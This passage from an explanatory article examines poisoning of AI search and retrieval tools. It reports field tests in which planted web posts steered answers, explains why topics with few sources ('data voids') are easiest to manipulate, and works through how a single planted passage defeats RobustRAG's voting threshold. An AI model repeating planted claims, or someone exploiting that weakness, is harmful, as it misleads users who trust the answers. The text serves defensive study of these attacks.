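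Once a tool had cited a post about the made-up concept, 32.2% of its later answers contained a planted detail, which is closer to the laboratory results. The remaining difference is hard to interpret. Unlike the made-up concept, the laboratory questions had correct answers that competed with the false ones. But the laboratory attackers wrote each passage to force one particular answer, while the Fudan team only checked whether distinctive details appeared.

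The field tests also leave out much that a safe design would have to handle. Liu and colleagues excluded medical questions for ethical reasons and did not test prompt injections. For their opinion topic, they measured whether a tool used the planted posts, but not whether it represented the existing disagreement fairly.

### Questions with few good sources

Researchers call a topic with little reliable information online a data void. Attackers can control answers most easily on these topics because several protections are missing at once. A planted page has few relevant competitors, so it doesn't need to outrank established sites. The model has learned little or nothing about the subject in training, so it can't recognise the claim as false. No accurate passage contradicts the planted one, so there is no conflict to detect.

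Even a strong voting method gives little protection here. Suppose RobustRAG retrieves ten passages, one planted and nine irrelevant. The model answers "I don't know" for each irrelevant passage, and the system discards those answers. With one answer left, the threshold for keeping a keyword is min(0.2 × 1, 3) = 0.2 votes, so the planted answer passes with its single vote. Requiring support from several sites would stop a single planted page, but the Fudan team had posted its made-up concept on nine sites.

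The Cornell simulation also supports this. Hardly any user-generated pages recurred in searches about weight-loss supplements, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities' pages dominate those results. They couldn't measure the attack's effect on that topic because the agents never retrieved an altered page. When agents did retrieve the altered page for questions about alternatives to a roadside assistance club, they named the fictional service in 45% to 100% of reports.

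Nobody knows how many real questions fall into a data void. According to BGR, Google said that about 15% of searches in 2025 were new, but a new search may just be a new way of asking about a well-covered subject. Chatbots encourage long, specific questions, which probably make data voids more common.

Refusing to answer whenever there is only one source would also exclude honest information, such as the opening hours of a new shop, which may be listed only on its own website. A more useful answer would name the source and say that no independent source confirms the claim. For ProPublica's oil storage company, the answer would have reported the award as a claim on the company's own website. Many independent guidelines give the maximum dose of an established painkiller, so an attacker has to outweigh them all. A drug approved last week may have only the manufacturer's page, in which case one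 convincing forgery could be half of the evidence.
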